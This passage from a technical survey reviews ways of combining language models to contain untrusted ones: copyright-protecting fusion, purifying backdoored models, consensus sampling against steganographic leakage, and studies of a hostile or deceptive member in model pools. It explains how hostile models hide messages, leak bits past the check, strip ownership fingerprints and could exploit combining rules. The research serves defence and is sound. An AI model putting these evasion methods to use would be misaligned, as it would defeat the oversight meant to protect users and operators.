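|---|---|---|---|
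| Model trained on the text | 1,432 | 1,484 | 1,229 |
| Token-by-token CP-Δ, geometric mean | 279 | 252 | 34 |
| Filter that blocks ten-token copies | 161 | 105 | 61 |
| CP-Fuse | 69 | 52 | 27 |
| Model trained on the other half | 44 | 37 | 24 |

Abad and colleagues report that CP-Fuse reduces copying more than 25-fold. By these figures, the reduction was about 21-fold for code and 46-fold for stories. CP-Fuse copied barely more from the stories than a model that had never seen them. It solved about as many programming problems as the overtrained models, and its stories were equally fluent. Giving it longer openings of a memorised story did not noticeably lengthen the exact matches.

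This depends on keeping each work out of one model's training data, which is easy in an experiment with 6,000 examples. A company cannot rely on pairing two existing models from different developers to achieve this. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compared models from three providers and found that they had memorised largely the same words of the same books, probably because their training data overlapped. Even removing a text from the training data may not be enough. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) retrained a model several times on filtered data, and each time it could still complete some of the removed passages.

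### A small clean model beside a large one

Checking enough data to train two large models is expensive, but a developer may be able to check enough for a small one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, combined an untrusted large model $L$ with a small clean model $S$ by averaging their logits:

$$\ell(x)=w\,\ell_L(x)+(1-w)\,\ell_S(x)$$

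This is a product of experts with weights $w$ and $1-w$. At $w=0.5$ it is the geometric-mean version of CP-Δ, and the researchers rely on that algorithm's guarantee. The same proof covers other weights, and shows that the KL divergence from the combination to the small model is at most $\log(1/Z)/(1-w)$, where $Z$ is the product's normalising constant. The bound becomes looser as the large model's weight approaches 1.

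Li and colleagues made the untrusted models by training public ones on invented material: 300 unusual pieces of code, 300 prompts with insulting replies, and 400 items of personal data, including passwords. Smaller public models served as the clean ones. For copying and poisoning, the untrusted models were 13B and the clean ones 7B, all from the Llama family. For privacy, the untrusted model had 2.8 billion parameters and the clean one 160 million. The leakage columns in the table show average counts, and the first two include only matches of at least eight tokens.

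| Weight of large model | Copied code | Coding tasks solved, % | Planted insults | Logic questions, % | Leaked personal items | Word prediction, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.185 | 49.3 | 5.095 | 40.3 | 0.433 | 62.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.115 | 49.9 | 4.729 | 38.9 | 0.390 | 59.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.024 | 48.5 | 3.427 | 36.3 | 0.347 | 55.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 47.8 | 0.682 | 35.2 | 0.277 | 50.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 47.0 | 0.001 | 30.7 | 0.063 | 44.4 |
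| 0 | 0 | 45.7 | 0 | 27.0 | 0 | 37.9 |

A small, weak model can filter out what a large, strong one has memorised without overriding its correct reasoning, because the two models disagree more sharply about memorised tokens than about reasoning. Suppose the large model gives a memorised token odds of 99 to 1 over an ordinary one, while the small model gives the ordinary token odds of 10,000 to 1. The ordinary token wins if the large model's weight is below two thirds. On a logic question, the large model might give the right answer odds of 9 to 1 over a wrong one, while the small model gives the wrong answer odds of only 3 to 1. The right answer wins if the large model's weight is above one third. Any weight between one third and two thirds therefore removes the memorised token and keeps the right answer.

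When the small model is unsure, it hardly changes the large model's ranking. The harm comes when it is confidently wrong, or when it gives a rare but true fact as little probability as a password the large model has memorised.

The usable range of weights depends on the pair of models. For code, a weight of 0.4 eliminated the longer copies and lowered ability by 1.5 points. The same weight removed 87% of the planted insults and lowered scores on logic questions by five points, but a weight of 0.2 erased most of the large model's advantage in logic. No setting worked well for the privacy pair, where a weight of 0.4 lowered word prediction by 12 points and prevented only about a third of the leaks. Li and colleagues note that protecting privacy reduces ability more than fixing the other two problems does, but the small model in that test was also much further behind the large one, which may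 explain most of the difference.

In another experiment, the large model wrote the first two tokens and the small model wrote the rest. This removed nearly all the planted insults and left the test scores almost unchanged. However, answers on word-prediction and multiple-choice tests are only a token or two long, so the scores mostly measured the large model alone.

### Spending a budget

A fixed weight restrains the large model even at tokens that carry no risk. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the KL divergence from the clean model and recalculates the weights at every token to stay within that limit. Tokens on which the models agree use little of this allowance, and the rest carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks memorised, the reply starts with a smaller allowance.

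Anchored Decoding was tested with Llama 3.1 70B and a clean model of 1.8 billion parameters, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Methods were compared at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. In generated biographies, 53% of claims were correct with Anchored Decoding, 20% with CP-Fuse and 9% with the small model alone. CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage because it assumes two equally capable models. Anchored Decoding took about 1.1 times as long as generating with the 70B model alone.

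The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Vijayavallabh proved that a budget of $K$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms, sets no limit on copying a text that the clean model would write with a probability of $e^{-K}$ or more. An allowance of 3 nats per token, which Vijayavallabh takes as the setting of He and colleagues, adds up to 600 nats over 200 tokens. The clean model would write a typical 50-token stretch of a protected book with a probability of about $e^{-160}$, so the budget permits copying it in full, as it did for all 758 passages in the test. At 0.5 nats per token, the guarantee caps the probability of copying at only 63%, and a language-model judge found the text no better than the clean model's own.

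In practice, copying began only when the allowance per token approached the passage's own average, about 3.2 nats in the typical case above. The method can therefore suppress copying even when its guarantee is too weak to rule it out, but an allowance of 3 nats leaves little room for error.

### Losing the owner's mark

Some developers train a model to answer a particular prompt with a particular reply, known as a fingerprint. If they suspect that someone is running a stolen copy, they send the prompt and check whether the output begins with that reply, as *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes. The prompt and reply must be a pair that no other model would connect, which also makes the fingerprint easy to filter out.

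In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) combined models in groups of three and tested whether this suppressed three kinds of fingerprint. One method favours tokens that are likely under more than one model. It suppressed the fingerprint in every test, and on six ability benchmarks the group did at least as well as its best member. Another method has the models rate one another's complete replies. It suppressed 98% to 100% of two kinds of fingerprint but only 78% of the third, whose replies read more like normal answers.

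An existing method that averages the models' probabilities without requiring agreement suppressed every fingerprint in some tests but half or fewer in others. This is to be expected, because averaging may still leave a secret reply as the most likely one.

The filter cannot distinguish an owner's secret from an attacker's. *EverTracer* (2025) explains that developers plant these fingerprints with the same technique that attackers use to poison training data, so a combination that removes planted insults will tend to remove proof of ownership too. A developer could give all its models the same fingerprint, which should survive when someone combines two of them, but this would not protect against a thief who combines models from different owners.

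## Consensus sampling: answering only where several models agree

A planted insult is easy to recognise in a model's output, but other harms are not visible. A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or paragraph (steganography), and some schemes for doing this produce outputs that no efficient test can tell apart from normal ones. A model can also write a long program that works but contains a deliberate security hole, and no general procedure finds every such hole.

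Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for harms of this kind and released it in November 2025. They assume that an operator has several models and that some are safe, but nobody knows which. Comparing the probabilities that the models assign to an output can help where inspecting the output doesn't. As Kalai pointed out in a talk, a person looking at a picture of a cat can't say how likely they would have been to draw exactly that picture. A generative model can compute this probability, even for a picture that another model made. A picture with a hidden message is usually far more probable under the model that hid the message than under an ordinary one.

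The method therefore favours outputs that several models could plausibly have produced. It may discard the best answer if only one model can produce it. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because that model may be hostile.

### The algorithm

The operator has $k$ models and chooses two numbers. The first, $s$, is how many of the models the operator assumes to be safe. The second, $R$, is the maximum number of attempts. For each request, the software does the following:

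1. It picks one of the $k$ models at random and has it write a complete output $y$.
2. It computes the probability of $y$ under every model and sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest.
3. It accepts $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If it rejects $y$, it starts again. After $R$ rejections it abstains.

If $p_{(i)}(y)$ is the $i$-th lowest probability, the chance of acceptance in step 3 is

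$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(y)}$$

This ratio is at most 1. It equals 1 when all the models give $y$ the same probability and is close to 0 when one model gives $y$ a high probability and the others give it almost none.

Suppose there are three possible outputs, $a$, $b$ and $u$, of which $u$ is harmful. Two models are safe, the third is hostile, and the operator sets $s=2$.

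| In % | $a$ | $b$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Model 3 (hostile) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of all three | 36.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Average of the two lowest | 25.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Chance of acceptance | 68.2 | 66.7 | 0 |

A mixture would return $u$ one time in three, but consensus sampling never returns it because two models give it a probability of zero. Each attempt produces $a$ 25% of the time and $b$ 20% of the time, and fails the other 55%. With $R$ attempts, the chance of abstaining is $0.55^R$, or 55% with one attempt, 30% with two and 9% with four.

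With $s=3$, the software accepts everything, so the method becomes a mixture again. With $s=1$, it samples from the minimum, as CP-Δ does, and always abstains because the hostile model gives both $a$ and $b$ zero probability.

Because the software accepts or rejects complete outputs, it avoids the errors that come from normalising at each token. However, it has to generate a whole answer before it can reject it.

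### Why the risk stays bounded

Real safe models seldom give a harmful output a probability of exactly zero. Let $U$ be any set of unsafe outputs, and call the total probability that a model gives to $U$ its risk. Nobody needs to be able to list the members of $U$ or recognise them. If $q(U)$ is the chance that the algorithm returns something unsafe, then

$$q(U)\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)$$

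where $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the $i$-th lowest risk among the models. In words, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models.

The proof is short. In a single attempt, the chance of drawing $y$ is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities, written $g(y)$ here. There are at most $R$ attempts, so the chance of returning $y$ is at most $R\,g(y)$, and

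$$q(U)\le R\sum_{y\in U}g(y)$$

For any output $y$, the $s$ models with the lowest risk assign an average probability of at least $g(y)$, because $g(y)$ is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to $y$. The sum of $g(y)$ over $U$ is therefore at most the average risk of those $s$ models, which completes the proof.

The argument holds whatever the remaining models do, even if they cooperate and know the algorithm and the safe models' exact probabilities. If models 1 and 2 in the example each gave $u$ a probability of 1%, and $b$ correspondingly less, a mixture would return $u$ 34% of the time. Consensus sampling with $R=4$ would return it 2.0% of the time, and the theorem's upper bound is 4%.

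Kalai and colleagues also prove that the trade-off cannot be improved. Any other method that abstains no more often has a weaker guarantee in the worst case over all possible choices of the $s$ safe models. They started from the pointwise median, which resists a hostile minority in a similar way, but they know of no efficient way to sample from it.

### How often it abstains

Let $Z$ be the chance that one attempt ends in acceptance. This is the sum of $g(y)$ over all outputs, safe and unsafe. The attempts are independent, so the chance that all of them fail is

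$$q(\text{abstain})=(1-Z)^R$$

Hostile models can lower $Z$ by giving good outputs a probability of zero, but a majority of safe models limits how far $Z$ can fall. With two safe models out of three, the second-lowest probability of any output is at least the lower of the two safe models' probabilities, so $Z$ is at least half the overlap between the safe models. In the example, the overlap is 0.9 and $Z$ is 0.45, so the hostile model is already causing as much abstention as it can. Without a safe majority, the bound on risk still holds, but the hostile models can force the system to abstain on every request.

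An overlap of 0.2 guarantees that $Z$ is at least 0.1. To be sure of abstaining less than 5% of the time, the operator needs 29 attempts, which also raises the limit on risk to 29 times that of the safe models. That limit is acceptable if a safe model would do the harm once in a trillion answers, as one would hope for a particular hidden message. It is useless if a safe model does the harm 5% of the time, which is about how often Kalai suggested in the talk that today's models might give in to a jailbreak. He noted that even a guarantee of ten times that rate is worth little.

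### How much a hostile model can leak

A hostile model can still influence which of several harmless answers the user receives, and can use that choice to send a signal. Kalai and colleagues prove that the choice leaks at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per answer.

To see why, imagine that the safe models alone write $R$ candidate answers. A second procedure, which may consult the hostile models, then picks one of these candidates or abstains. With suitable rules for picking, this process gives exactly the same distribution of outputs as the real algorithm. So the hostile models influence only a choice among $R+1$ options, which is about 2.3 bits when $R=4$.

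The limit applies to each answer separately, so leaks add up over repeated requests. At 2.3 bits per answer, leaking a 67-bit secret takes at least 29 answers, which is few for a service in constant use. Reducing $R$ slows the leak but makes the system abstain more often.

### Hidden numbers in pictures

Kalai and colleagues tried the method with $s=2$ on pictures from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images token by token. They wrote 30 prompts, such as "a horse running through a meadow", and invented a 20-digit credit card number for each. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid the number in its choice of image tokens. The third source's pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them.

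| In % | Abstained | Returned a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0 | 33 |
| Consensus sampling, $R=1$ | 37 | 0 |
| Consensus sampling, $R=2$ | 23 | 0 |
| Consensus sampling, $R=3$ | 10 | 0 |
| Consensus sampling, $R=4$ | 0 | 0 |

With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals for the rates of zero extend to 12%. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely and $Z$ was about one half. The formula then predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for $R=1$ to $4$. These are slightly higher than the observed rates, so the absence of abstentions at $R=4$ is partly luck.

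The adversary gave one picture a probability of 100% and every other picture zero, which made it about as easy to catch as possible. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check. It shows that the calculation works on a real image model, but because it used two copies of one model, it can't show how often separately trained safe models would agree.

The other experiment used random 64-bit strings. One safe source gave each bit a 50% chance of being 1, and the other gave it a 52% chance. The hostile source fixed between 1 and 16 of the bits to encode a secret. A one-bit secret appears by chance in about half of all random strings, so there was little to suppress. The method suppressed longer secrets more strongly because they appear by chance less often. A 16-bit secret appears in about one in 65,000 strings from the 50% source.

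### Long answers rarely overlap

The method's main practical problem is that even small differences between safe models shrink their overlap as outputs get longer. The two safe sources in the bit experiment differ by only two percentage points per bit, and their overlap over 64 bits is still about 87%. It would be about 61% over 640 bits, 11% over 6,400 bits, and less than one in a million over 64,000 bits.

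Small differences between language models can accumulate in the same way. Kalai and colleagues point out that the loss may be less steep, because a model that reads a half-finished text tends to continue in the same style, even if it would have begun the text differently. But they note that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap between language models trained by identical methods.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on real text. In one test, they trained two models to open their replies with different code words. With $s=1$, the system abstained on all 64 requests, even with up to 64 attempts at each. This was a harsh test because each model was very unlikely to produce a reply that opened with the other's code word.

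In a second test, closer to ordinary use, the researchers fine-tuned versions of a 7B Qwen model to classify short commands by intent and to give medical advice. Some versions were trained on harmful medical advice and others on sound advice. The researchers then ran consensus sampling on groups of four versions, with up to 20 attempts per request. With $s=1$, it returned an answer for 321 to 326 of the 360 short commands, but for only one or two of the 80 medical requests.

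With $s=3$ and one harmful version in the group, consensus sampling returned all the classifications and 78 medical answers, one of them harmful. The acceptance formula explains the difference from $s=1$. If two of the four models give an answer the same nonzero probability and the other two give it zero, the chance of acceptance is two thirds with $s=3$ and zero with $s=1$. The three harmless versions were also trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so their outputs probably overlapped more than those of models from separate developers would.

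An operator can measure the overlap of two models before relying on it. It equals

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_1}\left[\min\left(1,\frac{p_2(y)}{p_1(y)}\right)\right]$$

Estimating the overlap means drawing texts from the first model, computing how probable each one is under the second relative to the first, capping the ratio at 1 and taking the average. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) analyse an equivalent estimate in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*. By their formula, about 600 texts are enough to estimate the overlap for one prompt to within five percentage points, with 90% confidence. This is precise enough to show that the overlap is low, but not to distinguish 1% from one in a billion, and the number of attempts needed depends on that difference. Price, Tian and colleagues also found that two programs running the same model weights can produce measurably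 different distributions, so even copies of one model may not overlap completely.

### Weaknesses that the models share

Consensus sampling gives no protection against a harm that all the models are likely to cause. It therefore defends better against planted triggers than against jailbreaks. For a trigger to work, an attacker has to plant it in more than $k-s$ of the models, or two of the three in the example, whereas some jailbreak prompts work on many models from different developers without any tampering.

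Models from different developers also make some of the same ordinary mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared the answers of four models from different families. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, two other benchmarks. The test compared final answers instead of probabilities and involved no hostile model, but it shows that agreement among separately developed models can be poor evidence that an answer is right.

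Similar models overlap more in their outputs, so consensus sampling abstains less often, but they are also more likely to share a fault. An operator therefore has to balance these two effects when choosing models.

### Replacing abstention with a fallback

A system that abstains on most requests is of little use, so Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) designed Reliable Consensus Sampling to eliminate abstention. The method first appeared in December 2025 in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. It makes the same $R$ attempts but records the rejected candidates. If every attempt fails, it selects the candidates that had the highest chance of acceptance, up to $s$ of them. For each, it adds up the $k-s$ highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the candidate with the largest total.

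The fallback's final choice ignores the lowest probabilities, to stop hostile models from blocking good answers by giving them very low values. But hostile models can also report very high probabilities, and the final choice favors outputs that have them. In the example with outputs $a$, $b$ and $u$, suppose $R=2$. If both attempts fail and either of them drew $u$, the fallback returns $u$, because the hostile model gives it 100% and no model gives $a$ or $b$ more than 60%. This happens 26% of the time. The original algorithm abstains 30% of the time and never returns $u$.

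The new guarantee reflects this weakness. If $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe, then

$$q(U)\le R\,\mu(U)+(1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

Cui and colleagues argue that the second term becomes negligible as $R$ grows. That is correct for a fixed $Z$ above zero, but if $Z$ is one in a million, the term becomes negligible only after millions of attempts. The fallback is therefore most dangerous when the models overlap least, which is when the original algorithm would abstain.

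Their simulations used probability distributions based on the outputs of three Qwen models, with altered versions for the hostile models. They report that the "safe rate", the share of all requests answered by a safe model, rose roughly fivefold. This rate counts every abstention as a failure. Subtracting safe answers and abstentions from 100% gives the share of requests answered by hostile models.

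| Share of requests in % | Original: safe model | Original: hostile model | Original: abstained | Reliable: safe model | Reliable: hostile model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile minority | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Half of the models hostile | 15.8 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| Hostile models colluding | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 32.1 |

Removing abstention roughly doubled the number of answers from hostile models in the first and last rows, but it also increased the share of answers users received that came from safe models, especially under collusion. Neither figure directly measures harm, since the original algorithm may accept a hostile model's answer because the safe models could easily have written it too.

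Cui and colleagues also propose dropping models that evaluators later find unsafe on similar tasks, and their procedure identified such models with about 90% accuracy. The procedure can't help with harmful outputs that no one ever recognises as harmful.

### Making safe models overlap more

Kalai and colleagues regard low overlap as the next problem to solve and suggest several approaches for later work. One is to have a small model, probably too weak to hide messages, write the answer from short hints given by the large models, which could then check the result. Another is to multiply the chance of acceptance by $2^L$, with a cap at 1. This reduces abstention but weakens the guarantee by the same factor, about 1,000 for $L=10$. They argue that a hostile model without information about the safe models' distributions may be unable to exploit the weaker guarantee.

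Research on faster text generation already includes methods for increasing the overlap between models. In speculative decoding, which Mitchell and colleagues used to speed up generation, a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The chance that a token is accepted equals the overlap between the two models' next-token distributions. *TVP* (2026) and *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) both train the small model to increase acceptance. The same training might help consensus sampling, but a safe model trained to imitate a hostile one could learn the behaviour that the comparison is supposed to expose.

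Narang and colleagues look for agreement at each token instead of over whole answers, and apply this to fine-tuning. A company may buy training data from several suppliers, any of which could have poisoned its data. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each supplier's data, have the copies jointly generate new answers to the training prompts, and then train a fresh copy on those answers. The final model answers every request and takes no more compute to run than any single model.

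One rule for combining the copies gives each token the lowest probability that any copy assigns it. Another, the base-relative minimum, compares each copy with the original model. If every copy has shifted a token's probability in the same direction, the rule keeps the smallest shift. Otherwise it restores the original probability. It then normalises the resulting probabilities. A third rule, the quorum, uses the third-highest of the four probabilities, so three copies are enough to support a token.

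The table shows how often the resulting systems gave harmful medical advice, depending on how many of the four copies had learned from harmful data. Each figure is based on 80 answers.

| Harmful medical answers in % | 1 of 4 harmful | 2 of 4 harmful | 3 of 4 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 21.3 | 23.8 | 42.5 |
| Minimum at each token | 10.0 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Quorum of three | 1.3 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
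| Base-relative minimum | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Fresh model trained on base-relative answers | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

These systems all classified 85% to 88% of the short commands correctly, compared with 66% for the original model, so they kept the skill the data was meant to teach. The base-relative rule worked even with three harmful copies because the one sound copy could block a change. The rule also depends on the original model being safe, and here that model gave harmful advice in only one of 80 answers. Because these rules normalise at each token, they lose the guarantee that consensus sampling has for whole answers.

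Narang and colleagues also tested a harm that is invisible in the training data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from another model's outputs that never mention it. Two copies learned from lists of numbers written by a model with a hidden preference for pandas or eagles, and from examples that taught them to end each reply with a joke. The fresh model trained on their base-relative answers still added the joke 86% of the time, but it named the two animals only 0.55 percentage points more often, combined, than the original model did. Consensus sampling over whole answers rarely abstained in this test, but it kept more of the animal preference.

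Requiring exact tokens to match can also discard content that the models agree on but word differently. When one copy introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", taking the minimum kept the joke in only 5 of 128 replies. The researchers then had each copy write a few short continuations at every step and counted continuations with similar meanings as supporting each other. This raised the count to 111, and the copies' unwanted code words still never appeared. However, the software converted each label to a standard form before comparing it, so this match was easier to find than one between two differently worded explanations would be.

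The approach also relies on the suppliers being separate. One attacker who poses as several suppliers can create the agreement the method checks for. Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers who know the rule and tailor their data to it.

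## One hostile model in a pool of collaborating models

Consensus sampling has a proof that covers any hostile minority. Most systems that combine models have no such proof, and developers often build them from models that strangers have published. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how one hostile member affects such systems.

The researchers began with five versions of a 7B Qwen2.5 model, each fine-tuned on different material, such as Python code or mathematics. They added a hostile model built from the same base. They made it hostile in four ways: prompting, activation steering (changing the model's internal state while it runs), supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They scored the pool on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, programming and following instructions.

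The study covers eight methods of collaboration, two at each of four levels:

- **Routing.** A router sends each question to one model, which answers alone. One router is a language model and the other is a graph neural network.
- **Text exchange.** The models read one another's answers and revise their own (debate), or comment on one another's answers first (feedback).
- **Logits.** One method averages the members' predictions at each token. The other contrasts the best member with the worst.
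- **Weights.** Software merges the models' learned numbers into a single model. "Greedy soup" adds a model to the merger only if it improves the score on a set of trial questions. DARE-TIES merges a thinned-out version of each model's changes.

### Routing lost most

The table gives average scores over the ten datasets, calculated from the paper's results. The last four columns give the pool's scores with each kind of hostile model. Prompting and activation steering were not compatible with the methods in the last four rows.

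| Average score in % | No hostile model | Prompted | Activation steering | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model router | 60.7 | 60.8 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 52.2 |
| Graph router | 54.5 | 52.7 | 36.4 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| Debate | 57.8 | 56.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| Feedback | 46.3 | 45.6 | 44.8 | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| Averaging logits | 48.7 | – | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Best against worst | 43.8 | – | – | 42.2 | 40.6 |
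| Greedy soup | 54.7 | – | – | 54.7 | 55.5 |
| DARE-TIES | 61.1 | – | – | 59.7 | 58.2 |

Yang and colleagues report that the graph router lost up to 35% of its score and the language-model router up to 22%. The plain averages in the table are 33% and 19%. When logits were averaged instead, the score did not fall on average.

The largest routing losses came from a hostile model made with activation steering, which was not tested on the logit methods. That model was nearly useless by itself, solving none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and scoring 0.3% on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should not fulfil. With the two kinds of hostile model that were tested on every method, the routers lost 9% to 14%, still more than any other method.

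A router picks one model to write the whole answer, so a hostile model's influence depends on how often the router picks it, and no fixed weight limits that influence. When the hostile model was trained by reinforcement learning, the graph router's CocoNot score fell from 61.3% to 18.4%.

Some of the damage may have occurred because adding a model changes what the router learns. On its own, the prompted model scored 58.8% on CocoNot, yet adding it cut the graph router's score from 61.3% to 30.2%, so the router probably also chose worse among the honest models. Comparing against a pool with an ordinary sixth model would have separated the two effects, but Yang and colleagues compared pools of six only with the original pool of five.

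The debate and feedback systems' scores fell little on average, but the fine-tuned hostile model cut the feedback system's CocoNot score from 29.6% to 14.8%. The hostile model trained by reinforcement learning raised the feedback system's average score.

A model that tries to persuade the others can do more harm. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a system in which six models write and revise answers and a seventh writes the final one. On a test of general questions, the system beat a GPT-4 model's answers 49.2% of the time. One deceptive member, instructed to argue for the opposite conclusion, reduced this to 37.9%, which eliminated the benefit of using several models. In a reading test, one deceptive member cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The final model was especially vulnerable in this test because it could not see the passage and had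 to rely on what the others wrote about it.

### Why averaging held up

Yang and colleagues attribute the result for averaging to each member's small weight. The bounds on one member's influence support this. With six equal members, a hostile one can raise a token's average probability by at most 17 percentage points. If the software averages logits and the other five members each favor one token over another by 9 to 1, the hostile member can reverse that preference only by giving odds of more than 59,049 to 1 the other way.

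It is unclear whether the experiment averaged logits or probabilities. The paper describes averaging logits, but its software comes from a library that *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes as averaging probabilities. With either method, the other models would outweigh an ordinary bad model.

Giving a hostile model a small weight reduces its influence but doesn't remove it. Narang and colleagues prove for two models that averaging their probabilities keeps part of any increase that only one of them introduced. If one of six models makes a token ten times as likely as the other five do, the average of all six probabilities still makes it 2.5 times as likely as those five do.

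The most convincing evidence comes from tests that the hostile model failed on its own. After reinforcement learning, it solved none of the HumanEval programming problems, but the averaged pool solved 85.0% with it and 82.9% without it. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the hostile model scored 17.2% alone, and the pool scored 60.3% with it and 58.2% without it.

The GSM8K results are much weaker evidence about averaging. The same hostile model scored 34.8% there, slightly more than the 33.1% of the unmodified Qwen model, so it could do little harm to the pool. The average over all datasets also hides the largest single drop, which was on the safety test CocoNot, where the score fell from 49.9% to 45.4% with this model in the pool.

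### How a subtracted model can still do harm

The other logit method did badly in some tests. It starts from the best member's logits and moves them away from the worst member's:

$$\ell(x)=\ell_{\text{best}}(x)+\lambda\,\bigl(\ell_{\text{best}}(x)-\ell_{\text{worst}}(x)\bigr)$$

This is the steering rule with the best member as both the large model and the tuned one. Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.2. As Feng and colleagues describe the method, the software first ranks the members on trial questions, so a hostile model can affect the output only if it ranks first or last.

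Adding the fine-tuned hostile model lowered the GSM8K score from 56.5% to 37.1%. Adding the one trained by reinforcement learning lowered it to 22.0% and also lowered the TruthfulQA score from 49.4% to 36.0%. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, the score rose from 44.0% to 69.9%, which is the intended effect of subtracting a bad model.

Yang and colleagues do not explain the losses or say where the hostile models ranked, so what follows is inference. On GSM8K, the hostile model trained by reinforcement learning probably ranked last. The original pool reached 56.5% with this method, which suggests that its best member scored well above the hostile model's 34.8%. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the pool scored 25.6% with either hostile model and without one. This would fit the hostile models ranking in the middle, where they have no effect.

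If the hostile model did come last, its weight cannot explain the damage. In the average, the honest members together have five times its weight. Here the best member has a weight of 1.2 and the worst has −0.2, a ratio of six to one in magnitude. The hostile model would therefore have had slightly less relative weight than in the average, yet it apparently did far more harm.

The minus sign may explain this result. A hostile model still predicts most tokens sensibly because it has to produce readable text. Averaging in these predictions supports the honest models, but subtracting them lowers the scores of the correct tokens.

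Let the best member prefer the right token to a wrong one by a margin $m$ in log-odds, and let the subtracted member prefer it by $h$. The combined log-odds are

$$(1+\lambda)\,m-\lambda h$$

With λ = 0.2, the wrong token scores higher than the right one when $h$ is more than six times $m$. If the best member gives the right token 60% and the wrong one 30%, its odds in favor of the right token are 2 to 1, and the system picks the wrong token if the subtracted member's odds exceed $2^6$, or 64 to 1. A subtracted member that gives the right token 99% and the wrong one 1% passes that threshold. A model that works through a problem normally and then states a false answer could do this. It would fail the trial questions and rank last, but still give the right token a high probability at most steps.

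*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) describes both this failure and the more familiar danger of steering, which is that a tiny probability in the subtracted model can promote a nonsensical token. Its remedy is a candidate filter that keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the best member's top token. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same formula as Yang and colleagues with a filter of this kind, and *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against leaving the filter out. The formula in *Among Us* has no filter. Adding one would block nonsensical tokens but not the wrong token at 30%.

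*EpiCoDe* (2025) similarly notes that the subtracted model's errors enter the result with weight λ and the opposite sign. It treats these errors as random, but a hostile model's errors can be deliberate.

The danger is smaller if the software works with probabilities, as Feng and colleagues describe. The subtracted member can then overturn only a lead of less than one sixth (about 17 percentage points), so the right token at 60% would stay ahead.

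### Limits of the experiment

Something in the set-up had already broken some of the combinations before the hostile model joined, so their scores were too low to reveal any harm it did. Averaging logits scored 28.2% on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives about 25%, while the unmodified Qwen model alone scored 61.3%. On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks, averaging scored 18.6% and the contrast method 0%, compared with 80.3% for Qwen alone. All replies were also limited to 256 tokens, which may have cut some answers short.

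The five honest models and the hostile one all shared a base model. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the study with five models from different families, but only on GSM8K with the graph router and debate. The hostile model lowered the score in five of eight cases.

The main results also concern a single hostile model. In further tests with the graph router and debate, five hostile models lowered scores by 88.0% on CocoNot, 58.9% on GSM8K and 51.5% on TruthfulQA. Hostile models that all misbehaved in the same way did more harm than a varied group.

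The most important limit is that the hostile models learned to give bad answers when working alone, and nobody trained them to exploit the combining rule. An attacker who knew the rule could report extreme log-probabilities if the system averages logits, or try to be ranked worst if the system subtracts its worst member's output. The results for averaging are therefore good evidence about members that are simply bad, but weak evidence about attackers who exploit the rule.

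### Finding the hostile member

Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of defence that try to exclude the hostile model. The first relies on the system's own members, which vote on which models look suspicious before a debate or a round of feedback. In a simpler version for the routers, one router chooses at random between its two top-ranked models, and the other uses its second choice when its confidence in the first is low.

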